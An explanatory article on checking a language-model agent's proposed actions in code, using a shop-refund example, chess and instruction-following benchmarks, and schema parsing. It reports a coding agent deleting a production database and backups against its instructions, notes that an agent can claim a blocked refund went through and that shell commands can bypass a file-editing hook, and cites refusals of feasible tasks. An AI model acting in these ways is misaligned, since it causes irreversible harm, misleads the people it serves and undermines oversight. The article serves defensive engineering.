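# Checking a language-model agent's actions before they run: parsing, legality checks and the alternative of longer prompts

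## What is an action validator, and where does it sit in an agent?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so other software has to read its output and carry out any action, such as moving a chess piece, refunding a customer or closing a valve. An action validator is a check inside that software that accepts or rejects each action the model proposes before the action runs. Developers can also try to keep a model within the rules by writing them into its instructions, and some systems do both. The two methods act on different parts of an agent and fail in different ways.

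### The model and the harness

Agents perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adjust what they do next, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness builds the prompts, processes the replies, calls external tools and keeps track of state, repeating this loop without a person steering each step. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness the "glue" between the model and its task.

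According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), people now mostly use the word "agent" for systems in which the model decides what to do and when. If a programmer has laid out the model calls beforehand, the system is called a workflow. The programmer of a workflow knows at which step money can move and can put a test there. In an agent, the model may propose a refund at any turn, so the test has to cover every turn.

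Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, write the harness as a pair of functions, with the model M between them:

```
c = φ(history, memory)        the harness builds the prompt
y ~ M( · | c)                 the model writes a reply
a = ψ(y, history, memory)     the harness turns the reply into an action
```

The squiggle in the middle line means that the reply is sampled, so the same prompt can yield different replies. The function ψ covers everything between the model's text and its outside effects, which for Ruan and colleagues includes parsing, validating, transforming, blocking and asking a person for confirmation. The prompt boundary is the point where the model's text, y, enters ψ and becomes input to code instead of part of an exchange of prompts and replies. A validator sits on the code side of that boundary, before execution.

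### One turn, with order 1042

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent with four tools: look up an order, refund, cancel, and escalate, which hands the conversation to staff. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the amount paid less any earlier refunds, and cancellations only before the order ships. Order 1042 cost $80. The shop has already refunded $30, and the courier delivered the parcel 12 days ago. The customer now asks for a refund.

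The facts about the order are in the shop's database, and together they make up the current state, s. At the start of the turn the harness assembles a prompt from the customer's message, the conversation so far, the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. The model does not see the database. It sees whatever the harness copied into the prompt, perhaps the result of a lookup several minutes old. It replies with a proposal to refund the full price:

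```
{"tool": "refund", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 80}
```

The model's output is still only a string, so no money has moved yet. The harness parses the string into a tool name and two arguments, and passes them to the validator along with the state. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026), such a check returns either EXEC(a), which submits the action for execution, or BLOCK(m), which returns a message m to the model. If the validator accepts the action, the harness calls the payment system, and the system's response becomes the observation in the next prompt. If the validator rejects it, the next prompt contains the message instead.

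OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes much the same cycle. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, such as one for refunding a lost order. It then receives a tool call from the model, executes code with the call's input and sends the output back. Because the application executes the code, the developer controls what happens between receiving a call and running it, which is where a validator goes.

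To accept or reject, the validator needs some representation of what the rules permit at this moment. The legal action set, written A(s), contains every action the rules permit in state s. For order 1042 it is short to describe:

```
refund of x is in A(s)  when  days since delivery ≤ 30
                        and   0 < x ≤ paid − already refunded

A(s) = { look up, escalate } ∪ { refund x : 0 < x ≤ $50 }
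```

The 12 days are within the limit, and $80 − $30 leaves $50. Cancellation is missing because the order has shipped. The set contains 5,000 different refunds, counted in whole cents, but the validator doesn't need to list them. It only has to test whether the proposed refund is in the set, and an $80 refund is not. The set also changes with the state. Once the shop refunds the remaining $50, or day 30 has passed, A(s) contains no refunds, and a proposal that was legal before becomes illegal. Researchers in AI planning call the problem of determining which actions are valid in a given state "action applicability", as Lou and colleagues note. It gets much harder when the rules are more complicated than a price and a date.

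### Well formed, permitted, wise

A validator can test the $80 proposal against three questions. Is it well formed? Is it permitted now? Is it wise?

The proposal is well formed because it names an existing tool and supplies an order number and a numeric amount. A call to a tool named "reimburse" would fail, as would a refund with no amount. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, an unknown tool name or malformed arguments raise an error before any tool runs, and separate checks cover the scenario's policy and whether the customer has consented. The format check doesn't look up the order, so it would give the same result for order 1042 as for an order that never existed.

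Whether the refund is permitted depends on the record, and the proposed refund fails this check by $30. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) separates the authority to act from the operational preconditions for acting. In its example, an agent has the authority to promote a backup database to primary but has no evidence that the backup is current. Similarly, the shop's agent has the credentials to issue refunds, but they don't establish that this refund is permitted. A lookup from ten minutes ago wouldn't establish it either if a member of staff could have refunded another $20 since then.

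If the model proposes $50 instead, the call is well formed and the rules permit it, but it may still be a poor decision. The customer's complaint may concern a cracked lid worth $6, or the earlier $30 may have already compensated for the same fault, and the price, delivery date and refund history would not show either. In industrial control, too, a permitted action can be a bad one. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated chemical plant in which an agent may request a reactor temperature between 325 and 340 kelvin. They point out that staying within these limits does not guarantee that the process will stay within safe operating conditions afterwards. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging industrial advice from language models, first uses a series of gates to decide whether an action is eligible, then ranks the eligible actions by usefulness, so a high usefulness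 score cannot make up for a failed gate.

The line between permitted and wise actions depends partly on which rules have been written down. If the shop adds a rule that refunds above $40 require a photograph of the damage, code can check something that was previously left to the agent's judgement, provided the harness records whether a photograph arrived. The agent still needs judgement for whatever the shop could not, or did not bother to, express as a rule. Real rulebooks already cover a lot. The customer-service policies that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) converts into run-time rules have hundreds of lines per domain, on bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments.

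Agent failures divide along roughly the same lines. Xu and colleagues distinguish actions that the environment cannot execute as written from actions that are executable but break the intended use of a tool, which is close to the difference between malformed and forbidden actions. They treat faulty reasoning as a separate category. Another category covers runs in which every action is valid but the agent makes no progress. A check on single actions can miss these failures, since an agent could look up order 1042 forty times in a row without breaking any of the shop's rules.

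### Changing the proposal and blocking the action

The shop can try to stop the $80 refund by adding a sentence to the prompt, "Never refund more than the amount paid less earlier refunds," or by putting the inequality above into the validator. In the notation of Ruan and colleagues, the sentence goes in through φ and the inequality is part of ψ.

The sentence makes an $80 proposal less likely but does not stop one from running. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the sentence the model answers this customer by proposing $80 in 60% of conversations, $50 in 30%, and escalation in 10%. If adding the sentence cuts the $80 proposals to 5%, 1,000 such conversations still produce 50 refunds that are each $30 too high, or $1,500 in total.

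The validator does the reverse. Without the sentence, the model still opens with $80 in 600 of the 1,000 conversations, and none of those refunds goes through. What happens next depends on the harness. If it simply samples again from the same prompt until a permitted proposal turns up, the outcomes are $50 in 75% of conversations and escalation in 25%, which is the original 30 to 10 with the forbidden part cut away. In general, each permitted action a ends up with probability

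```
P(a | c) / (sum of P(b | c) over all b in A(s))
```

Lou and colleagues accordingly describe this kind of harness as a rejection sampler. The formula also shows that removing the forbidden actions leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted ones unchanged, so a permission check does not help the model choose better between a $50 refund and a call to a colleague.

Anthropic draws the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can write standing instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of each session, but the documentation describes these as "context, not enforced configuration" and says strict compliance isn't guaranteed. To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic directs users to a hook, which is code that Claude Code runs at a set point, in this case just before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* explains that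 such a hook can deny the call and send the model a reason.

A block also influences the model, because the reason given for it becomes part of the next prompt. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives a retail example. A customer who had paid by gift card wanted a return refunded to a credit card, but the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The harness intercepted the refund call before it ran, leaving the shop's records unchanged, and returned the policy as the reason. After the model explained this and the customer agreed, a corrected call refunded $989.70 to the gift card.

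A validator can reliably block an action only if its rule is correct and every route to the action passes through the check. Engineers call a component an enforcement point if it meets the second condition and can stop what passes through it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a hook attached to Claude Code's file-editing tools does not fire when the model changes a file by running a shell command. A validator on tool calls also does not control what the agent tells the customer. After a blocked refund, the model can still write that the money is on its way, so *R2A-Sales* tests separately for claims of completion that no successful tool call supports.

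### How a check decides, and where it sits

So far the validator has been a line of arithmetic, which is only one way to check an action. Vyas and Mercangöz compare three methods a validator can use. Fixed rules test a proposal against written conditions. A simulation runs the proposed action on a model of the plant and checks the predicted consequences. A model judge is another call to a language model, which returns a verdict based on the proposal and the surrounding information. For order 1042, fixed code would compare $80 with $50, a simulation could post the refund to a copy of the accounts and check the resulting balance, and a model judge could read the conversation and assess whether a refund answers the complaint. These methods can also be combined. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a reviewing model answers yes-or-no questions about a proposed change to a customer's records, a logical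 expression in code combines the answers into a decision, and further code computes facts from the records themselves.

Whether the agent can skip a check depends on where the check sits, not on whether it uses fixed code or a model. The shop could offer its arithmetic to the agent as a fifth tool, "check refund", to call before refunding. The calculation would be exact, but the agent could skip it. If the payment service instead sent every refund to a model judge, the agent couldn't avoid the check, though the verdict might be wrong.

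In Claude Code, what a validator runs is a separate choice from where it is configured. A hook at the same point before a tool call can run a shell command, query an outside service, prompt a Claude model or start a second agent that inspects files. Any of these hooks can be set in a project file, which the guide says users can ask Claude itself to edit, or in settings that an organisation manages centrally, where users cannot disable it with their own setting. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, protective interlocks sit below whichever validator is in use, and the agents can neither change the thresholds that trigger the interlocks nor override their commands.

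## How often do agents break rules that the prompt states?

Chess makes broken rules easy to count because ordinary code can check whether a move is legal. In 2025 Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, held a chess competition for language models in its Game Arena. Illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a figure that Lou and colleagues cite as a reason for putting legality checks in code. Because the figure is a share of losses, it doesn't show how often the model made illegal moves. A model that lost only nine games in a hundred, seven of them through illegal moves, would also come out at 78%. Google has since released newer Flash models, so the figure describes an older one.

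### Forfeits in LLM CHESS

A fuller count appeared in December 2025. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had each model play 30 games as Black against an opponent that picks its legal moves at random. At every turn the prompt offers the model three commands:

```
get_current_board      shows the position
get_legal_moves        lists every legal move
make_move e7e5         plays a move and ends the turn
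```

Code searches the reply for one of these commands. A reply without one counts as unparseable, and a `make_move` that breaks the rules of chess counts as an illegal move. After either mistake, the model gets an error message and another try. It forfeits the game after three bad replies to the same request, or after ten exchanges without a move.

Forfeits ended 71.9% of games for the 29 ordinary models and 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate working before they answer. Both averages understate how often models forfeit, because they leave out 35 more models that forfeited every game. Rates also varied widely within each group. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never forfeited, while DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, forfeited 58% of its games in a longer series. GPT-4 Turbo, an ordinary model, never forfeited either, but it rarely won, and 93% of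 its games reached the 100-move limit.

Across 76 models, 62% of the mistakes were replies that could not be parsed and 38% were illegal moves. Some of the illegal moves came right after the model had requested the list of legal ones. When Kolasani and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 model write the final reply from suggestions by DeepSeek-R1 and others, every game reached its natural end.

Dividing forfeits per game by turns per game also gives a rough estimate of the forfeit rate per turn. An ordinary model's game lasted 74 half-moves on average, or 37 turns for the model, so 0.719 forfeits per game is about 1.9% per turn. The same calculation gives 0.5% for the reasoning models.

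Kolasani and colleagues also varied what two reasoning models could see, scoring them so that 50% means as many wins as losses. When the prompt listed the legal moves at every turn, instead of leaving the model to ask for them, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 93.3% and Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7% to 68.3%. When the models could not see the legal moves at all, o4-mini's score fell by 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by 27, according to the appendix of *LLM CHESS*. The main text reports that o4-mini improved to 86.7%, but it compares runs that used different board notations. The runs without legal moves used a notation that records castling rights, and with that notation o4-mini had scored 95.0% when it could ask for legal moves, which is the baseline the appendix uses. At 30 games per setting, 8 points is two or three games, so only Grok's drop is convincing.

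### As the rules pile up

A language model's training covers the rules of chess but not a particular shop's refund policy, which may run to dozens of rules. Several benchmarks measure how well models follow such a list as it grows.

In IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz and colleagues released in July 2025, 20 models had to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 prescribed words. Kutomanov (2026) summarizes the results in *Instruction Capacity*. When 500 words were prescribed, the best model included 68% of them. Some models, including o3, were almost flawless up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4's performance declined linearly, and GPT-4o's declined exponentially. When the models had to include many words, their errors were mostly omissions.

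In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested newer models with a stricter score. Each model wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules fixed the essay's form: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the opening word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Code checked every rule. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Each cell below gives the share of 160 replies that broke no rule.

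| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No model produced a flawless reply at 120 or 160 rules. One missed word in 80 spoils a reply, so a model could keep 95% of the rules and still almost never keep all of them. Even so, the score falls faster than the added chances to fail would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 gave flawless replies 93.8% of the time at ten rules, so if rules fail independently, it kept each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its replies would be flawless at 40 rules, but Eliav found 24%, which implies about 96.5% reliability per rule. Reliability fell even though the rules in the longer lists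 were easier on average.

Models can follow far fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested models on one to twelve rules at a time, drawn from a set of 36, such as avoiding a given letter throughout or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5 followed every rule in at least half of its replies when given up to six rules, Claude Opus 4.7 when given up to five, and Gemini 3.1 Pro when given up to three. Twelve of the 15 models managed two or fewer.

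Part of this comes from the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16,384. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the feasible tasks that they failed. The benchmark counts a refusal of a feasible task as a failure, although refusing costs a shop far less than issuing a wrong refund.

Some rules also conflict with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) reports that tension between instructions increases with their number and is an important reason why compliance falls. For instance, having to include forty required words makes it harder to stay within a word limit. But compliance also falls when the rules don't conflict. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an older small model, lists of one-word substitutions to make in a meaningless text, so the rules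 did not affect each other. The model made 95% of the substitutions correctly only when the list had no more than about 37 rules.

### Longer prompts and longer conversations

Unlike an essay, which has to satisfy every rule on the list, a refund request might involve six of a shop's 200 rules, and the agent has to find and apply those six. Two other benchmarks come closer to testing this. One of them, *AGENTIF* (2025), uses instructions that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Kutomanov, who describes the instructions as coming from real agent applications, reports that the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them and that models did especially badly with tool descriptions.

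Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, gave nine models 200 tasks that require tools. The prompts imposed an average of seven types of constraint, such as a maximum number of tool calls or a requirement to obtain authorisation before accessing certain data. No model completed more than 20% of the tasks while keeping to every constraint, and models violated constraints in over half of the cases. The violation rate is the better measure of obedience, because the tasks are difficult even without the constraints and the completion rate also drops when a model fails to solve the problem.

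An agent's prompt also grows as it works, because every reply and tool result is added to it. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked models for single facts from an invented reference work of up to about 512,000 tokens. All five models answered almost every question correctly when the work was no longer than 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text and 87% when the same facts were in tables. With the longest version, Claude Sonnet 5 found between 67% and 87%, depending on the format. Retrieving a fact is easier than obeying a rule, but a model has to find a rule, such as the refund limit, before it can apply it.

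Models also become less likely to follow rules as a conversation goes on. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow constraints for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. A model judged the replies, so these figures may be inaccurate. Kutomanov cites a comparison by Harada and colleagues in which a model judge found that 66% of replies satisfied all ten of their instructions, while a program found that 21% did.

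Developers can recover some of the lost compliance by repeating their instructions. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark where requirements accumulate over 20 turns, restating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22 points on average, according to Kutomanov. Rearranging the prompt is less dependable. Eliav moved the list of 160 rules from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

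### From one step to fifty

For the shop, what matters is whether any step in a conversation broke a rule. Suppose an agent obeys on 98% of its steps, which is about how often the ordinary models in *LLM CHESS* got through a turn without forfeiting. If errors are independent, the chance of a run without violations is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for every step:

```
 10 steps    0.98^10   ≈ 82%
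 50 steps    0.98^50   ≈ 36%
100 steps    0.98^100  ≈ 13%
```

To get through 50 steps without a violation 95% of the time, the agent would have to obey on 99.9% of them.

Real errors are seldom independent, so the 36% estimate can be too low or too high. It is too low when violations cluster in certain conversations. For example, an agent might break no rules in nine conversations out of ten but break one on 20% of steps in the tenth, where the customer's case confuses it. It would still follow the rules on 98% of steps overall, but about 90% of its 50-step conversations would be free of violations. Vasileva found similar clustering. Giving a model five attempts at the same task produced only about two-fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because a model that failed once tended to fail again.

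The estimate is too high when reliability declines during a run. If the agent's compliance falls steadily from 98% at the first step to 90% at step 50, fewer than 5% of runs finish without breaking a rule. SEQUOR measured a larger decline than this for a single constraint. A developer who tests only short conversations would miss this kind of decline.

An average over steps can also mislead when only a few steps carry risk, because it depends on the mix of steps as well as on the agent. Suppose a 50-step run has 45 lookups, which cannot break the refund rules, and 5 refunds, each of which the agent has an 80% chance of getting right. The average is again 98%, and the probability of a clean run is 0.8^5, or 33%, close to the simple estimate. If the same agent handles 20 refunds in its 50 steps, the probability falls to about 1%.

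### The database deletion of April 2026

In these probabilities, a $30 overpayment and a catastrophe also each count as one violation. In April 2026 a company's founder said that a coding agent had deleted the entire production database behind the company's live service, along with all the backups. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus in Cursor, an AI code editor. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) retells the case and links to a report in Live Science.

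Lambert presents the deletion as an example of agents going against their stated instructions but does not quote those instructions. The Live Science headline quotes a confession from the agent, "I violated every principle I was given." A model generates such a confession from the conversation so far, like any other text, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

The agent deleted both the database and the backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The provider accepted the call, and evidently nothing required a person to confirm it first. A written prohibition would not have changed what the agent was technically able to do.

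Lambert blames leaving control with the model. He argues that a prompt instruction competes with everything the model learned in training, and that the instruction may be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the context window. In his own assistant, code holds every call that could change data until he approves it, and he believes this would have prevented the deletion. It would have, provided the code blocked that particular call and the agent could not reach the provider through a shell. Either way, backups that the same credential could not delete would have limited the damage.

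The incident does not give a failure rate, because no one has counted the coding agents that had similar access that month and deleted nothing.

### Rules that strong models keep

Models now reliably follow many simple rules stated in a prompt. When Vasileva gave the 15 models one rule at a time, they produced the right number of paragraphs 100% of the time, avoided digits 99% and avoided a forbidden word 98%. Those averages include weak models. In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed ten rules at once in 150 of 160 replies.

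Models also keep following some of these rules when the prompt contains others. Averaged over prompts with one to twelve rules, models still avoided the forbidden word 90% of the time, but compliance with the paragraph count fell to 40%. Vasileva attributes the difference to whether a rule takes a single decision or requires the model to keep track of something while it writes. Kutomanov cites a compatible result from Mittal, who gave models a second, demanding task alongside their formatting rules and found that they broke prohibitions hardly more often. By analogy, a shop could expect an agent to follow "never offer store credit" in its prompt more reliably than "keep this customer's refunds below $200 a month", which requires a running total.

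In one of the strongest results in *LLM CHESS*, o3 at its medium reasoning setting played 48 games, or roughly 960 turns, without forfeiting. It could request the list of legal moves and had three tries each turn, so it may have made mistakes more often than it forfeited. Zero forfeits in 960 turns is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, a shop that decides 10,000 refund requests daily would have about 30 violations a day.

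## How is the model's text turned into an action that code can check?

Before code can compare an $80 refund with a $50 limit, it has to find the number 80 in the model's reply. This step often fails. In *LLM CHESS*, unparseable replies were more common than illegal moves. A harness finds the tool call, parses it, checks it against a schema, normalises the values and builds one action object that it can test.

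### From a reply to a refund

The model's reply may mix an explanation for the customer with a tool call. Providers' tool-calling interfaces return the call separately from the prose, but the arguments may still arrive as a string. In sample code from OpenAI, the application parses that string before it runs the function. If the model writes the call in ordinary text, the harness has to search for the call and may not find one. "I'll refund the customer now" contains no call, so in Xu and colleagues' terms it is an action the environment cannot execute as written. A reply can also contain too many calls. If the model writes out the $80 refund to explain why it is proposing $50 instead, a harness that takes the first JSON object will pick the wrong one.

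Next, a parser converts the text of the call into named values, such as 1042 for `order_id`. A single misplaced character can make the whole text invalid. The harness then compares the values with a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and value ranges that the call must have. For the refund tool it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tool":     {"const": "refund"},
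    "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["tool", "order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All three fields are compulsory, the last line rules out any others, and the amount has to be a number above zero.

Normalising converts the values to the form that the rest of the program uses. If the shop keeps its accounts in whole cents, $80 becomes 8,000. The conversion can go wrong because most programming languages store 19.99 as a slightly smaller number. Multiplying it by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the fraction refunds $19.98. Finally, the harness builds an object such as `Refund(order=1042, cents=8000)`, which a validator can test against A(s).

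Here are four replies that fail at different points. In the first, `<fence>` stands for a line of three backticks, which sets off a block of code in Markdown, a common format for web text.

```
fenced          <fence>json
                {"tool": "refund", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 50}
                <fence>

missing field   {"tool": "refund", "amount": 50}

wrong type      {"tool": "refund", "order_id": 1042, "amount": "80 dollars"}

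over the limit  {"tool": "refund", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 80}
```

The fenced reply contains a permitted refund, but a JSON parser fails at the first backtick. The reply without an order number parses but fails the schema check. The reply with "80 dollars" also parses but fails that check, because the quotation marks make the value text and the schema requires a number. The plain $80 refund passes every step and becomes a valid action object, even though the shop may refund only $50 more on this order.

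The shop could add a $50 maximum to the schema, but the model chooses the order number in the same call, and $50 would be the wrong limit for any other order. The harness would have to write a new schema for each order, fixing both the order number and the maximum. That schema would be a copy of A(s) made before the model replied, and it would go out of date if a staff member issued a refund in the meantime.

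Values can also be wrong without breaking any rule. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the prompt asked for JSON, every reply matched the schema, but 17 contained a wrong value, usually the duration or the topic. In a separate run, where software enforced the schema during generation, the model responded to a request for a 30-minute meeting with a call that set the duration to 180 minutes. This passed because the schema only required a whole number of at least 1.

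### Strict and lenient parsing

A strict parser rejects anything that departs from the expected form, while a lenient one tries to repair it. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, can do either. According to Pydantic's *Strict Mode*, the library converts the text "123" to the number 123 by default when a field requires an integer, but raises an error in strict mode. Developers can choose the mode for a single check, a single field or a whole class of objects. The shop could accept an order number in quotation marks but require an unquoted number for the amount. "80 dollars" fails in both modes because Pydantic does not strip words from a number.

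Strict parsing causes false rejections, such as refusing the permitted $50 refund because of its fence. Lenient parsing can cause something worse, an action that the model never proposed. A workable rule is to repair a reply only if it has a single possible reading:

| Defect | Possible readings | Repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply consists of one fenced JSON object | The object inside | Yes |
| Amount is `"80"` | 80 | Yes |
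| Amount is `"80 dollars"` | $80, or several if the shop sells in both US and Canadian dollars | Only with one kind of dollar |
| Amount is `"1.500"` | 1.5, or 1,500 in much of Europe | No |
| No order number | Any of the customer's orders | No |
| Reply breaks off after `"amount": 5` | $5, $50, $5.99 and so on | No |

It is risky for the harness to fill in a missing order number from the customer's latest order, because the customer may be writing about an older one, and a refund on the wrong order can satisfy every rule in the shop's policy. Completing a reply that was cut off is risky for the same reason. Adding the missing brace produces valid JSON and a permitted refund of $5, when the model may have been about to write $50.

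Removing a code fence is safe when the reply contains nothing outside it. If there is other text, the model may be quoting a call that it advises against. The harness also shouldn't use the refund rules to decide what the reply means. If it changes $80 to $50 because the rules permit only $50, it is making a new decision about the customer's refund, not just correcting the notation.

### Correct answers that a parser rejects

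Strict parsing can reject many correct answers. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked models to solve mathematics problems and return a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. They counted a reply as usable only if the answer was correct and the reply parsed as JSON with both fields present. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and on the harder problems of a set called MATH. They tested GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, only on GSM8K.

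The experiment compared five set-ups. One gave the models the problem with no system prompt. Another used a short handwritten prompt that asked for a JSON object and named its fields. Two more enforced JSON syntax during generation, and the last used a prompt written by AloLab, a method that Galeone and colleagues developed. The table gives results on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K for the three set-ups that did not enforce the syntax.

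| Model | Correct, no system prompt | Usable, no system prompt | Usable, short JSON prompt | Usable, AloLab prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 0% | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.1% | 0% | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% |

The zeros without a system prompt are unsurprising, since nothing in the input asked for JSON. Under the short prompt, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o scored zero because they put their JSON inside a code fence, which the strict parser rejected. A more lenient parser, which Galeone and colleagues used only to mark the mathematics, found the correct answer in 95.7% of GPT-4o's replies and 88.4% of Gemma 2's.

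AloLab changes only the system prompt, not the model or the parser. It starts from the short prompt and has the model answer 150 practice problems. Code checks whether each reply is valid JSON and has the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for recurring faults and rewrites the prompt to prevent them. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that did best on 100 other problems. For GPT-4o, the decisive change was an explicit instruction not to use fences.

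A few lines of code that remove the fence would probably have worked just as well. For both GPT-4o and Gemma, the lenient parser scored slightly higher than AloLab. The comparison is not exact, because the lenient parser also accepted answers from elsewhere in the reply, and Galeone and colleagues did not test fence removal on its own.

Some failures did require a different prompt. On MATH, the short prompt suggested LaTeX, a formula notation whose commands begin with a backslash. JSON reserves the backslash for its own codes, and only 47.4% of Llama's replies were valid JSON. With AloLab's instruction to write `sqrt(5)` instead of `\sqrt{5}`, the share of usable replies rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. JSON has no code `\s`, so `\sqrt` causes a parsing error. Galeone and colleagues also list `\times`, the multiplication sign, as invalid, but `\t` is the JSON code for a tab, so a standard parser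 accepts it and returns a tab followed by "imes".

AloLab does not always find a good prompt. When the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompts, Llama's usable share on GSM8K averaged 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. In two of five runs on MATH, Qwen wrote doubled backslashes that the parser did not recognise, which made nearly all of its correct answers unusable. In 1.5% to 1.8% of the remaining failures under AloLab, the reasoning field reached the right answer but the answer field contained a different one. A harness cannot safely repair such a reply, because either answer could be the intended one.

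All of these tests ran models from 2024 on mathematics problems, so they don't show how often newer models add fences to tool calls, particularly now that providers offer to enforce the format.

### What providers and libraries guarantee

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes two modes. JSON mode ensures, with some exceptions, that a reply parses, but it doesn't constrain the reply's fields, so a refund without an order number would be allowed. The stronger mode, Structured Outputs, also makes the reply match the developer's schema, which would prevent both the missing order number and an amount given as "80 dollars". For tool calls, OpenAI tells developers to turn on schema matching by setting `strict: true` in the tool's definition. Google's *Structured outputs* describes a similar schema mode for Gemini models and suggests it for tool inputs.

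Anthropic's equivalent guarantees that a call names an existing tool and that its arguments have the right types. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, without this mode a booking tool that needs the number 2 might receive the text "two" or "2" instead. Anthropic blocks tokens that would break the schema as the model writes.

The providers enforce different parts of a schema. OpenAI supports numeric limits for its standard models, so it can require a refund to exceed zero. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists such limits as unsupported. Most of the helper functions in Anthropic's client libraries remove a numeric limit before sending the schema and add it to the field's description as a hint to the model. Some helpers then check the reply against the original limit, but at least one, a TypeScript function for plain JSON schemas, does not. The shop should therefore test for negative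 refunds in its own code. Anthropic also caps strict tools at 20 per request, so an agent with more tools than that cannot have the guarantee for all of them.

Both companies warn that, even with a supported schema, a reply may not match if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its output limit. The harness can detect these cases from the status returned with the reply, which it should check before trying any repair. Anthropic adds that Claude may change the capitalisation of a value chosen from a fixed list. It advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing such values and to avoid lists in which two values differ only in capitalisation. In such a list, a miscapitalised value could be ambiguous.

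A schema can also lead a model to invent a value. OpenAI warns that models always try to fit the schema, even when the input is unrelated to it. If a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number and the model calls the refund tool anyway, it has to supply some integer, which will look like any other order number. The shop can reduce this risk by allowing `null`, the JSON value for "nothing", in that field. The harness can then ask the customer for the number.

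A validation library such as Pydantic checks a reply after it arrives, whichever model produced it. It either returns an object with the declared types or raises an error. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Python libraries both accept Pydantic classes, so a developer can use one definition for the request and the check. But neither Pydantic nor a provider's schema mode looks up order 1042, so the $80 refund passes both.

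### Checking and executing the same object

A validator protects the shop only if the payment system acts on the values that the validator tested. These two versions of the code look almost alike:

```
unsafe:   if allowed(parse(text), s):
              pay(text)

safe:     action = parse(text)
          if allowed(action, s):
              pay(action)
```

In the unsafe version, the payment system receives the original text and has to parse it again, and two parsers can read the same text differently. JSON parsers disagree, for example, about objects that repeat a field:

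```
{"tool": "refund", "order_id": 1042, "amount": 50, "amount": 80}
```

If the model's text gives a refund amount of $50 and then another of $80, some parsers keep the first and others keep the last. A validator whose parser keeps the first would approve a $50 refund, but a payment system whose parser keeps the last would pay $80.

Type conversion can create the same gap. Suppose the refund tool has a yes-or-no field for returning the item to stock, and the model writes "no" as text. Pydantic's *Conversion Table* includes "no" among the strings the library converts to false by default. But Python treats any non-empty string as true in a condition, so a function that tests the original value would restock the item. Pydantic also warns that its default conversion can lose information, so the object may differ from what the model wrote.

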